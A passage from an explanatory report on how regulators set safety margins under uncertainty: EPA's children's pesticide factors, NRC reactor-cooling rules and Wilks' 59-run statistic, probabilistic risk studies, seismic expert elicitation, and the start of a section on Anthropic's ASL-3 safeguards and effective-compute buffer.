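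A court enforced the burden of proof in 2011, after the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged a threefold factor for the insecticide dichlorvos. The judges held that, for some of its risk assessments, EPA hadn't identified reliable data or explained how they showed that a factor below 10 was safe. Forced by the law to give its reasons, EPA published a longer explanation in 2012 but kept the factor at 3. It admitted that it had used "a form of short-hand that hid rather than elucidated its reasoning".

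EPA also splits the children's factor into kinetic and dynamic parts. The National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* reports that in 2011 EPA dropped the dynamic part for pyrethroids, another group of insecticides, because it judged that it understood their effects on the nervous system well enough. That left a factor of 3 for possible differences in how children's bodies handle the chemicals. In its *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*, EPA concluded from new data that it could drop that part too.

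Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate, shows how hard it is to decide whether data are good enough. In 2000, when it was the country's most widely used household pesticide, EPA applied the full factor, and the manufacturer agreed to end nearly all household uses. EPA used the full factor again in a 2016 assessment. In 2017, when it refused a petition to ban residues in food, it lowered the factor to 1 based on an unpublished study from the manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences. The study found that repeated doses of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram affected the enzyme in female rat pups about as much as 1.0 did in adults, so the pups were only slightly more sensitive.

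EPA had kept the factor for organophosphates because of doubts about brain development, and studies of children had linked chlorpyrifos to harm. The study, which EPA considered well designed, may well have been reliable evidence about the enzyme, but a precise measurement of one effect can't justify removing a factor that covers uncertainty about another. EPA's Inspector General had warned in 2006 that the tests the agency required didn't sufficiently examine behaviour, learning or memory in developing animals. A pesticide could therefore have all the required studies without adequate tests of the effects that worried people most.

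## Reactor cooling accidents: prescribed cautious models and realistic ones

EPA applies its uncertainty factors at the end of an assessment, by dividing a dose, whereas American nuclear regulators put the caution into the calculation itself. From 1974 they told reactor operators which accident to assume, and which equations and pessimistic numbers to use. In 1988 they let operators use a realistic calculation instead, as long as they also estimated how wrong it might be.

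### The accident and the limits

Water carries heat away from the fuel in American power reactors. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, most of the water turns to steam and escapes within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first several percent of full power. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) then has to refill the reactor with water before the fuel gets too hot. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which produces more heat, releases hydrogen and makes the tubes brittle. Brittle tubes could shatter when cold water reaches them, and the fuel might collapse into a heap that water can't cool.

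The Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over in 1975. Its staff wrote in the *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) that a large, sudden break of this kind had never happened in piping of the quality used for reactor cooling. They required protection against it anyway, under a principle called defence in depth. Designers first try to prevent accidents, then add systems that correct malfunctions, and finally install equipment to limit the damage if those measures fail.

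The agency issued interim cooling criteria in June 1971, partly in response to its own small-scale tests, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975). It then held 125 days of public hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals took part. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 4 January 1974. It limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and the calculated oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. It also limits hydrogen and requires the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

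The temperature and oxidation limits are meant to ensure that the core can still be cooled, and *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) describes them as surrogates for coolability. They are useful because engineers can calculate a temperature much more easily than they can predict how thousands of damaged fuel rods will settle.

### Why the regulator prescribed the calculation

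An appendix to the rule, Appendix K, told operators how to calculate the temperature. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff later counted about 40 required and acceptable features. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the current text in the government's online code of regulations, still includes these:

| Part of the calculation | What operators must assume |
|---|---|
| Power before the break | 1.02 times the licensed level, unless the operator shows that its instruments are more accurate |
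| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard, as if the reactor had been running forever |
| Reaction of zirconium with steam | A 1962 equation, with an unlimited supply of steam |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has occurred |
| Emergency water injected while escaping steam can sweep it away (in one type of reactor) | None of it reaches the core |

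The pessimistic assumptions compound. The Atomic Energy Commission thought assuming 102% power and endless operation probably overstated decay heat by 5–15%. Multiplying by a further 1.2 gives a figure 26–38% above what the draft standard implies for a more typical reactor. The agency also thought its treatment of heat removal during the first seconds probably added a safety margin of several hundred degrees Fahrenheit.

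A limit on calculated temperature does little to constrain an operator who can choose how to calculate it. The manufacturers disagreed about how much emergency water would be swept out through the break. Babcock & Wilcox offered three formulas, and the staff adopted the most cautious. Westinghouse proposed a less cautious one but hadn't compared it with tests using steam and water. The staff rejected it but said they might accept it later with suitable evidence.

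The staff also lacked the knowledge to assess a realistic model. An analyst needs a best estimate to work out how uncertain a prediction is, and in 1973 nobody understood the physics well enough to produce a reliable one. The staff argued that safety required only a calculated severity that a real accident was unlikely to exceed, not an accurate prediction.

This left them unable to say how cautious the calculation was. The coalition of objectors asked whether changing the inputs within their ranges of uncertainty could make an acceptable result unacceptable. The staff's witnesses replied that the question made no sense, because nobody could find the total margin by adding up pessimistic assumptions. They were right about the arithmetic, but the objectors had identified a real gap, since an operator could meet every requirement without anyone knowing how far the fuel was from danger.

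The agency's outside advisers supported the strict approach. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) acknowledged evidence for less restrictive calculations but called for more analysis and experiments before any relaxation. The committee also wanted much of the research to go into better cooling systems, not only into better calculations.

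### The experiments and the 1988 rule

The research took more than a decade. A draft staff paper attached to Minners's *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* (1985) put the total cost at over $1.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had paid almost half, and the Department of Energy, industry and foreign researchers had paid the rest. Some teams tested how steam and water cool bundles of heated rods. Others built scaled-down cooling systems to study a whole accident. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, researchers drained the coolant from a small working reactor.

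Temperatures in the LOFT tests were more than 600 °F (about 330 °C) lower than Appendix K methods predicted. Researchers repeated the large-break tests with different pump settings and with parts of the emergency cooling disabled, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that cladding temperatures still stayed well below the licensing limit. Its staff also concluded that the prescribed decay heat was more than 20% too high early in an accident.

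One equation that Appendix K allowed turned out to be unsafe under some conditions because it overestimated how quickly steam and water droplets would cool the fuel. The Commission barred its use in new models under those conditions but let operators keep using it in models already approved, because the other assumptions more than made up for the error. That permission ends once an operator makes changes that lower the calculated temperature by 50 °F (28 °C) or more. Analysts can't safely remove excess caution from a calculation like this without checking whether it offsets an error elsewhere.

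The staff considered several ways to use the new knowledge, including realistic models combined with a lower temperature limit. They chose to keep the existing limit and require operators to allow for uncertainty in the calculation. Warren Minners, a branch chief at the Commission, supported the change but called the draft's treatment of uncertainty "a fatal flaw". The draft didn't specify how cautious an operator's answer had to be, so he expected staff to judge each application ad hoc. EPA's standard for departures also left the required degree of caution unspecified.

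The final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), requires only "a high level of probability" that a reactor will stay within the limits, though the Commission added that it considered the 95th percentile adequate. Operators who choose a realistic model must compare it with experiments and estimate the uncertainty in the method and the inputs. Those who don't need the extra flexibility can keep using Appendix K. Both routes have the same temperature limit and must cover the most severe pipe breaks, so "realistic" describes how operators calculate the accident, not how likely it is.

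### Why 59 runs are enough

Operators needed a practical way to find the 95th percentile. A computer model of the accident has many uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat and the rate at which water escapes. An analyst can assign each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, and calculate the peak temperature. Repeating this produces a spread of temperatures.

Call the true 95th percentile T. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below T. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below T is 0.95ⁿ. In every other case, at least one run reaches T, so the highest result is at least as high as the 95th percentile. The analyst can therefore be confident of having covered 95% of outcomes with probability

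1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 0.949 with 58 runs and 0.952 with 59, so 59 is the smallest number of runs that gives at least 95% confidence. If the hottest of the 59 runs is below 2,200 °F, the reactor passes.

Engineers call this Wilks' formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the spread, so a model with 50 uncertain inputs needs no more runs than a model with five. It does depend on how demanding the standard is:

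| Share of outcomes to cover | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The hottest of 59 runs usually overshoots the 95th percentile. On average it lies at about the 98th, so an operator may report a temperature well above the one it needs to. An operator who does 93 runs can use the second-highest temperature with the same confidence, and this is usually closer to the true 95th percentile. Operators therefore get some benefit from doing more runs, and a small sample doesn't make the reactor look safer.

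The operator has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a reactor just misses the standard, with 5% of possible outcomes above the limit. It has about a 5% chance of passing on one set of 59 runs. If the operator can draw ten sets and report only the best, the chance rises to about 39%.

The formula doesn't account for model uncertainty. If the computer model omits a way for cladding to fail, all 59 runs will omit it, and only comparison with experiments can reveal the gap.

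Analysts use the approach well outside the original American rule. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes a requirement that cladding stay below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability. *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU* (Hallee, 2019) applies similar statistics to a test reactor that was changing its fuel.

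### What operators gained and what critics feared

The cooling calculation had been limiting how much power some reactors could produce. Westinghouse, which had 47 plants in operation in 1988, said the calculation was limiting most of them. The Commission expected the new rule to allow power increases of up to about 5%, worth between $18 million and $127 million per plant over time. If 40 plants had gained that much, the total would have been between $0.7 billion and $5 billion, compared with the $1.5 billion spent on research. A less cautious calculation could also make a different accident less likely, because operators could rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons hit the reactor vessel, which becomes brittle with age.

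Commissioner James Asselstine had asked for public comment on whether the rule should specify a degree of caution and whether the Commission should delay power increases until it had resolved other safety issues. A reactor running at higher power contains more radioactive material that could escape in a meltdown. The Commission answered that a 5% power increase would make a negligible difference compared with the uncertainty about how much material would escape.

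One critic said the Commission was acting only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The Commission replied that large margins had made sense in 1974, when little was known, but that maintaining unnecessary ones used resources that could improve safety elsewhere. That is a good argument for reducing a margin that experiments have measured. But nobody had yet tried the new uncertainty methods in practice, apart from one General Electric model, and some expert reviewers doubted that the Commission could successfully demonstrate its own method for every stage of an accident.

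The same critic pointed out that full-scale tests of emergency water being swept out of the reactor weren't finished. The Commission said finishing them would only reduce the uncertainty. One full-scale test had shown more margin than expected, but the Commission had just dealt with an equation that research had shown to be less cautious than engineers thought.

Operators using the prescribed route later received a smaller concession. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000) reviewed a change that let operators assume less than 102% of licensed power if their instruments were accurate enough. An operator whose measurements are within 0.5% can assume 100.5% and raise the plant's licensed power by about 1.5% without changing the power used in the accident calculation. The measurement replaces only part of the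 default, as with EPA's data-derived factors.

Some later research suggested that the limits themselves weren't strict enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits after researchers found other ways for cladding to become brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation and can then become brittle with less than 17% oxidation. In March 2016, staff asked the commissioners to approve a final version (McCree's *Draft Final Rule*), but the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still gave the 1974 limits in July 2026. The Commission also rejected two petitions from Mark Leyse, who argued from experiments on damaged fuel that parts of the rule weren't cautious enough (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Calculated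 Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*).

Errors in the temperature limit matter more with a realistic model. When the calculation overstates the temperature by 600 °F, the limit can be somewhat too high without putting anyone in danger. Once operators have used that margin to produce more power, they rely much more on the limit being right.

### Estimating the risk of a whole plant

The cooling rule covers what happens after a pipe breaks but doesn't estimate how often pipes break or what else might go wrong. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that regulators had wanted such probabilities for decades. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the first full attempt to estimate them, published as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

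His team began with events that could start an accident and listed the safety systems that would have to respond. They drew a branch for each system working or failing, and estimated each system's chance of failure from the reliability of its parts and its operators. Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence of branches gives the likelihood of that sequence, and adding up the harmful sequences gives the total risk.

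The multiplication is accurate only if the analyst has correctly identified which failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if they share a power supply that fails one time in 1,000 and stops both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who overlooks the shared supply will underestimate the risk elevenfold, even if the pumps have been tested accurately.

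Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with everyday risks and with meteorites. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in September 1978 that the methods were valuable but the study had understated its uncertainties. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. The Commission then withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

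In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped slowly, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break at the centre of the cooling rule. According to the American Nuclear Society, the accident restored the study's credibility. One accident can't confirm a probability of one in 20,000, but this one supported the team's ranking of the dangers.

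The accident also showed a drawback of focusing on the worst case. Much of the attention had gone to calculations for the largest pipe break, although small breaks were more likely. Afterward, the Commission told the industry to make its small-break models more realistic, because operators need to know what will actually happen if they are to respond correctly.

Critics continued to doubt the numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that plants' risk assessments assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed. For rare events such as large earthquakes, analysts had to rely partly on pooled expert judgement.

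In a 1995 policy statement, the Commission decided to use probability estimates more widely, but as a complement to its fixed requirements and to defence in depth. It calls this approach "risk-informed". Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, explains how operators can use such estimates to justify changes at a plant. A change must comply with existing rules unless the operator also requests an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor the results.

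The guide also limits how much the estimated risk may rise:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | The Commission's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Consider the change, normally without a full estimate of the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Consider it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally refuse |

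The guide applies similar but stricter limits to large early releases of radioactive material. Comparing estimates for a plant before and after a change avoids some of the problems Lewis's group identified, because an error that affects both estimates equally mostly cancels out. If analysts have missed a type of accident, the fixed requirements still provide some protection.

### Why regulators could trust the realistic cooling models

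A cooling model has to predict only one type of accident, whereas Rasmussen's team had to anticipate everything that could go wrong at a plant. Reactor designs also changed little. Four manufacturers had built America's reactors, and dozens of plants shared the same basic design, so an experiment could stay useful for decades. Researchers could reproduce the main stages of the accident and compare the measured temperatures with the model's predictions.

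Since 1974 everyone had also agreed on what to measure, so an operator who got a bad result for peak temperature couldn't switch to a more favorable test. Experts could still dispute the limit, but two who disagreed about a model could settle much of the argument by checking its predictions against the same experiments.

The Commission could also check the models itself. It had paid for much of the research and had its own accident programs. It said twenty years of experience had shown that independent analysis was the most effective way to review a company's methods. It expected only three or four general models, each needing about a year of one staff member's time. Companies had to supply their complete computer programs on request.

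Operators must also report errors they discover after approval. If the errors and changes add up to more than 50 °F, operators have 30 days to tell the Commission. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the operator has to report a total of 70 °F, even though the calculated temperature has risen by only 10 °F. The Commission wanted to know about large errors in either direction because they cast doubt on the whole model.

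Companies still use the realistic route, and Westinghouse (2024) describes one such licensed model. But the industry now wants to use more highly enriched fuel and keep it in reactors longer. In an accident, such fuel may break into fragments and spill out of burst cladding. The 2026 review treats this problem as central to the proposed change. Even if a model has been accurate for older fuel, no one can assume it works for the new fuel until experiments have tested it on that fuel.

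## Earthquake risk at nuclear plants: how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled disagreeing experts

Engineers could not test estimates of earthquake risk with experiments, as they could their cooling models. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists still disagree about what causes them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore had to rely on experts' judgement, and in the 1980s two groups of experts gave it very different estimates of the risk at the same plants.

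The experts had to estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur in each area, and how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Analysts combine these estimates into the yearly chance that shaking at a plant will exceed a given level, a method called probabilistic seismic hazard analysis.

### Two studies of the same plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) urged the Commission to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The Commission was already paying Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to develop methods for this. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), eleven experts each divided the region into zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in every zone. Five others supplied models of how shaking weakens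 with distance. Livermore then ran a computer simulation for each of the 55 possible pairs of one expert from the first group and one from the second.

The Commission also recommended that the nuclear industry do its own study. A group of utilities hired the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose study covered 56 of Livermore's 69 sites. EPRI put its earthquake experts into six teams and let its own analysts choose and weight three models of ground motion.

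Both groups published their main results in 1989. Their mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer, according to *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the report of a committee set up in response to the dispute.

The Department of Energy (DOE), which has nuclear sites of its own, also had to decide which figures to use. DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) advises against using either study's mean directly. DOE saw an "extreme difference" between the two studies' means and between their 85th percentiles, but general agreement between their medians.

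Two studies can agree on the median and disagree on the mean if one has a much wider spread. For moderate shaking, EPRI's 85th percentile was 3 to 3.5 times its median, and a calculation published by DOE puts Livermore's ratio at about twice that. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, the 85th percentile is 1.04 standard deviations above the median, so

s = ln(ratio) ÷ 1.04

and the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, as in Finkel's argument about cancer risks. With a ratio of 3.5, the mean is 2.1 times the median. With a ratio of 7, it is 5.8 times. Livermore's mean would therefore be almost three times EPRI's even if the medians were identical. The real gap was often larger, because this comparison leaves out the Livermore expert whose model raised the average most.

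### Why Livermore's average was so high

DOE found that the studies had used some of the same experts and broadly similar inputs. The studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty.

Part of the trouble came from the way Livermore had asked its questions. Seismologists usually describe earthquake rates with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − bm

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. Livermore had sent its experts questionnaires asking for a range for a and a range for b. But the two numbers are linked, because a higher a fits the same earthquake record only if b is higher too. An invented example shows what happens if a computer ignores the link:

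| Values | Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more | Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3.0, b = 0.9 | One every 4 years | One every 2,000 years |
| a = 3.5, b = 1.0 | One every 3 years | One every 3,200 years |
| a = 3.5, b = 0.8 | Two a year | One every 130 years |

The first two rows would fit roughly the same earthquake record. The third row predicts eight times as many small earthquakes as the first, which people would have noticed, and about sixteen times as many large ones. An expert could find each number in the third row plausible on its own but not believe the combination.

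In 1992 Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them graphs of recorded earthquakes, and asked directly how many they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred rates hardly changed, but their ranges became much narrower. Sobel reports that this change alone cut the mean risk of shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity about fivefold. New answers about ground motion cut it by as much as tenfold at some sites and not at all at others. Together the revisions reduced the mean by a factor of 5 to 30 and brought it closer to EPRI's. The largest remaining differences were at sites on soil and in areas with few earthquakes.

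The other problem was one of the five ground-motion experts, called Expert 5 in the documents. His model had the most effect at sites on rock. A reviewer quoted by DOE calculated that including him raised the estimated peak shaking by 25–40%. The effect on the estimated probability of a given level of shaking is larger, because that probability falls quickly as shaking gets stronger. In Livermore's revised figures for the Arkansas plant, shaking a third stronger is about half as likely.

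DOE told its sites to start from the medians of both studies, leaving Expert 5 out of Livermore's. It then scaled the results up to approximate a mean. By that time Expert 5 had changed his model, and preliminary new results for DOE's Savannah River site were closer to the old estimate without him than to the one that included him, which supports DOE's decision. But removing the highest estimate after seeing the results can also be a way to get a convenient answer, so it matters whether the rule for removing experts was set beforehand.

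### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 5 = 0.000208

or about 1 in 4,800. For the geometric mean, multiply the five numbers and take the fifth root:

(0.00001⁴ × 0.001)^(1/5) = 0.000025

or about 1 in 40,000. The median is the middle answer, 1 in 100,000. The three results also respond differently when somebody changes their mind:

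| Method | Original answers | The fifth expert says 1 in 100 | The other four say 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean, so the mean would hardly change if the other four experts lowered theirs tenfold. As with Finkel's chemicals, the mean is still the right figure for expected harm across many plants, provided each expert is equally likely to be correct. Using the mean is cautious in practice because one high estimate raises it far more than one low estimate lowers it.

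With the geometric mean, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate cancel out. That makes sense if the two errors are equally bad, but an overestimate may lead to unnecessary concrete and an underestimate to a damaged reactor. A single expert who answers "zero" also makes the result zero.

A regulator who uses the median of the experts' estimates sides with the majority. No single careless answer can change the median much, but two experts out of five could be right about a serious danger and have no effect on it. The best method depends on how the regulator weighs a missed danger against a false alarm, so it can't be chosen on statistical grounds alone. Anyone combining forecasts of AI-assisted biological attacks faces the same choice.

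The mean also exceeds the median in real estimates, even after Livermore's revision. For shaking at about a quarter of the force of gravity at the Arkansas plant, Sobel gives a median of about 1 in 61,000 a year and a mean of about 1 in 14,000. For shaking four times as strong, the mean is ten times the median. The Commission chose the median when it set a benchmark for the earthquakes that new plants must withstand. According to the Commission, this was a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, based on the median risk that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 existing sites.

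### The committee's aim

The Commission, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some people wanted it to work out which study was correct, but its seven members decided that recommending a better method would be more useful. They concluded that such studies differed mainly because of procedure, and that procedural mistakes could be harder for a reviewer to find than technical ones.

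The committee (Budnitz and colleagues) wanted each study to represent "the center, the body, and the range of technical interpretations" that informed scientists would reach if they all had the same data and could discuss it. The range should cover every technically supportable view, with more weight on the better-supported ones. The committee didn't want experts to negotiate an agreed number, because that number might reflect the strongest personality in the room and could hide real uncertainty.

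Experts who disagree about the science can still agree on how to weight the competing models. In two workshops where the committee tested its ideas, participants disagreed about which ground-motion model was best. But when the committee asked them to divide weight among all the models, their answers were remarkably similar.

### Roles and workshops

The procedure depends on experts knowing which job they are doing. A proponent argues for one theory. An evaluator weighs all the theories, including any of her own. One person may do both jobs, but not at the same time. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as the faults near a plant. An integrator combines the evaluations and takes responsibility for the result. Earlier studies spread responsibility among experts, analysts and sponsors, and some experts felt that the final numbers had little to do with them.

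For the hardest questions, a small team acts as facilitator and integrator. It should include someone who knows the science and someone who knows how to get probability estimates from experts. The team first decides which questions matter enough to need a panel. It then takes nominations and chooses panel members for their expertise, their willingness to consider rival theories and the time they can give. The committee recommended agreeing in advance on the grounds for removing a panel member. A study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, listed three: promoting one theory to the exclusion of all others, failing to do the work, and being hostile or disruptive.

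Next, the team makes sure everyone is answering the same question. An earlier study asked experts at what pressure the containment building of the Peach Bottom reactor would fail, and each interpreted the question somewhat differently. Panel members also practise expressing their beliefs as probabilities, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

The committee described the workshops in most detail for ground motion:

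1. A reviewer circulates a paper on the available data, and a large group discusses it at a first workshop. Specialists explain the strengths and weaknesses of each method.
2. Proponents run their models for the same set of cases, such as a magnitude 6 earthquake 10 kilometres away, and explain their assumptions.
3. A panel of evaluators studies the results and makes its own estimates for the same cases, using whatever mixture of models each member prefers.
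4. At a second workshop, the evaluators question the proponents and each other. The facilitators try to find out whether people disagree about the data, the theory or only the wording.
5. The evaluators revise their estimates. They then give a second set, estimating what the wider scientific community would conclude if it had gone through the same process.

The facilitators also challenge the ranges. If an evaluator's range is much narrower than the spread of her colleagues' estimates, the facilitators ask whether she thinks the others are almost certainly wrong.

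The integrator tries to make it fair to weight all the evaluators equally. They should have seen the same evidence, be equally credible and together represent their field. If one of them still holds an extreme view that he can't support with data or reasoning, the integrator may give him less weight. The committee's reason was that one expert on a panel of five may hold a view shared by only one in a hundred specialists. In the example above, cutting the fifth expert's weight from a fifth to a hundredth changes the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

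This avoids having to identify the worst expert, but it makes a theory's weight depend on its popularity. If a scientist is alone because she is the first to notice something, her theory would also get a weight of one hundredth. The committee protects her by letting her try to persuade the other evaluators, who can then give her theory more weight.

### Four levels of effort

Few questions justify a full panel, so the committee described four levels of study:

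| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How they learn what other scientists think |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator | Reads the literature and draws on experience |
| 2 | An integrator | Also contacts proponents and people who know the site |
| 3 | An integrator | Also brings these people together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by a facilitating team | Hears the debate, gives individual estimates and advises on combining them |

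A study can use different levels for different questions. For a large bridge in Illinois, the committee imagined a Level 3 debate on how often huge earthquakes had struck in the distant past and a Level 1 review of everything else.

Every level includes peer review, which might take 10–20% of the total effort at Level 1. For complex questions, the committee strongly recommended reviewers who follow the work from the start, because someone who reads only the final report can't correct a badly run workshop. Reviewers who follow the work lose some independence by taking part in it.

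The Commission has since added two sets of practical guidance. To prepare for them, USGS scientists held three workshops attended by about 40 people, including four members of the original committee. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009), the scientists expected the committee's general philosophy to stay the same while the practical methods kept changing, and found that updating an old study raises very different problems from starting a new one. In 2012 the Commission published a companion to the original report, based on 15 years of studies. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance again but kept the four levels.

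### Cost, later use and agreement between studies

The committee thought sponsors of the most important studies could afford to spend a million dollars or more, in 1997 prices. Each workshop lasts two or three days but takes months to prepare, and evaluators need about another month to finish their estimates.

The largest later project in the eastern and central United States, a Level 3 study of where earthquakes occur and how often, took longer still. It ran from April 2008 to December 2011, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. The researchers used records going back to 1568. Their model replaced the ones from the late 1980s, and the Commission asked plants to use it when they reassessed their earthquake risk after the 2011 Fukushima accident, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard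 analysis at US nuclear plants*. The government and the industry had jointly sponsored the new model, so they no longer had to argue over two rival ones. *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021) collects the results for each plant.

It is less certain whether separate panels would now agree better. The best evidence is Livermore's second round of questions, which brought its results closer to EPRI's without much change in the experts' preferred earthquake rates. This suggests that much of the original gap came from poor questions. But these were largely the same experts, and Livermore knew by then that its estimates were the higher ones. A stronger test would give two independent panels the same data and question and have both follow the full procedure.

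Agreement can also be short-lived. The committee hoped that a well-run study would stay valid for five to ten years unless major new evidence appeared. In 2004, preliminary USGS work implied that the risk behind the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1-in-100,000 benchmark was really 6 or 7 in 100,000 for the same 29 sites. The Commission attributed the increase mainly to new models of ground motion, so even a perfect record of what scientists believed in the early 1990s would not have shown it.

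### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious objection to the higher study levels is their cost. The committee replied that sponsors with less money could use a lower level and accept less confidence in the result, provided they still described the uncertainty honestly. That is reasonable for an ordinary building, but a nuclear plant's owner pays for much of the work and benefits from a low estimate, so the regulator must be able to require a higher level.

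The result also depends on who takes part. Open nominations, written criteria and outside review make it harder to pack a panel, but the facilitators still choose its members and can remove someone who won't consider other theories, even though that person may be right rather than stubborn. The committee addressed this by inviting committed advocates as proponents, who present their arguments to the panel but don't control the weights.

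Critics also worry about false precision. A curve that runs from a yearly risk of 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 9,000, as the Arkansas plant's does, can look like a measurement when it mostly records opinion. For this reason, the committee wanted officials to see the whole range, and warned that an average alone would be incomplete when uncertainty is very large. But, as with formaldehyde, the range covers only theories that somebody has thought of.

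A National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's report in 1997. The Council's *Summary and Conclusions* praised the report's "substantial contributions" but noted that the report dealt much more with questioning experts than with calculating a risk from their answers.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how accurate the experts are. The selection criteria cover reputation, experience and open-mindedness, but not performance on questions with known answers. Testing that would show whether an expert's ranges are usually too narrow and let an integrator give more weight to experts who do well, although skill at predicting common, small earthquakes might not carry over to rare, large ones. Recorded shaking helps only a little. When researchers compared the two studies' ground-motion models with measurements from the eastern United States, DOE reported that several of the models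 fitted. Regulators would also learn almost nothing from 60 years without severe shaking at a plant about whether the yearly risk was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the chance of such a quiet period is about 99% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

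## Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards without a finding, and its later change of policy

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards meant for models that can help amateurs make biological and other weapons, though it hadn't determined that the model could do this. Anthropic acted under a rule it had adopted seven months earlier, when it admitted that it couldn't measure the safety buffer its first policy called for.

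### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was a stricter level for more dangerous models. Because developers keep improving models between tests, the policy also called for a buffer, measured in "effective compute". Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

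Under the sixfold buffer, a model was supposed to pass only if a successor with six times its effective compute would still be below the dangerous level. If the next test comes after a fourfold rise in effective compute, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model that only just passed leaves a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4) at that test.

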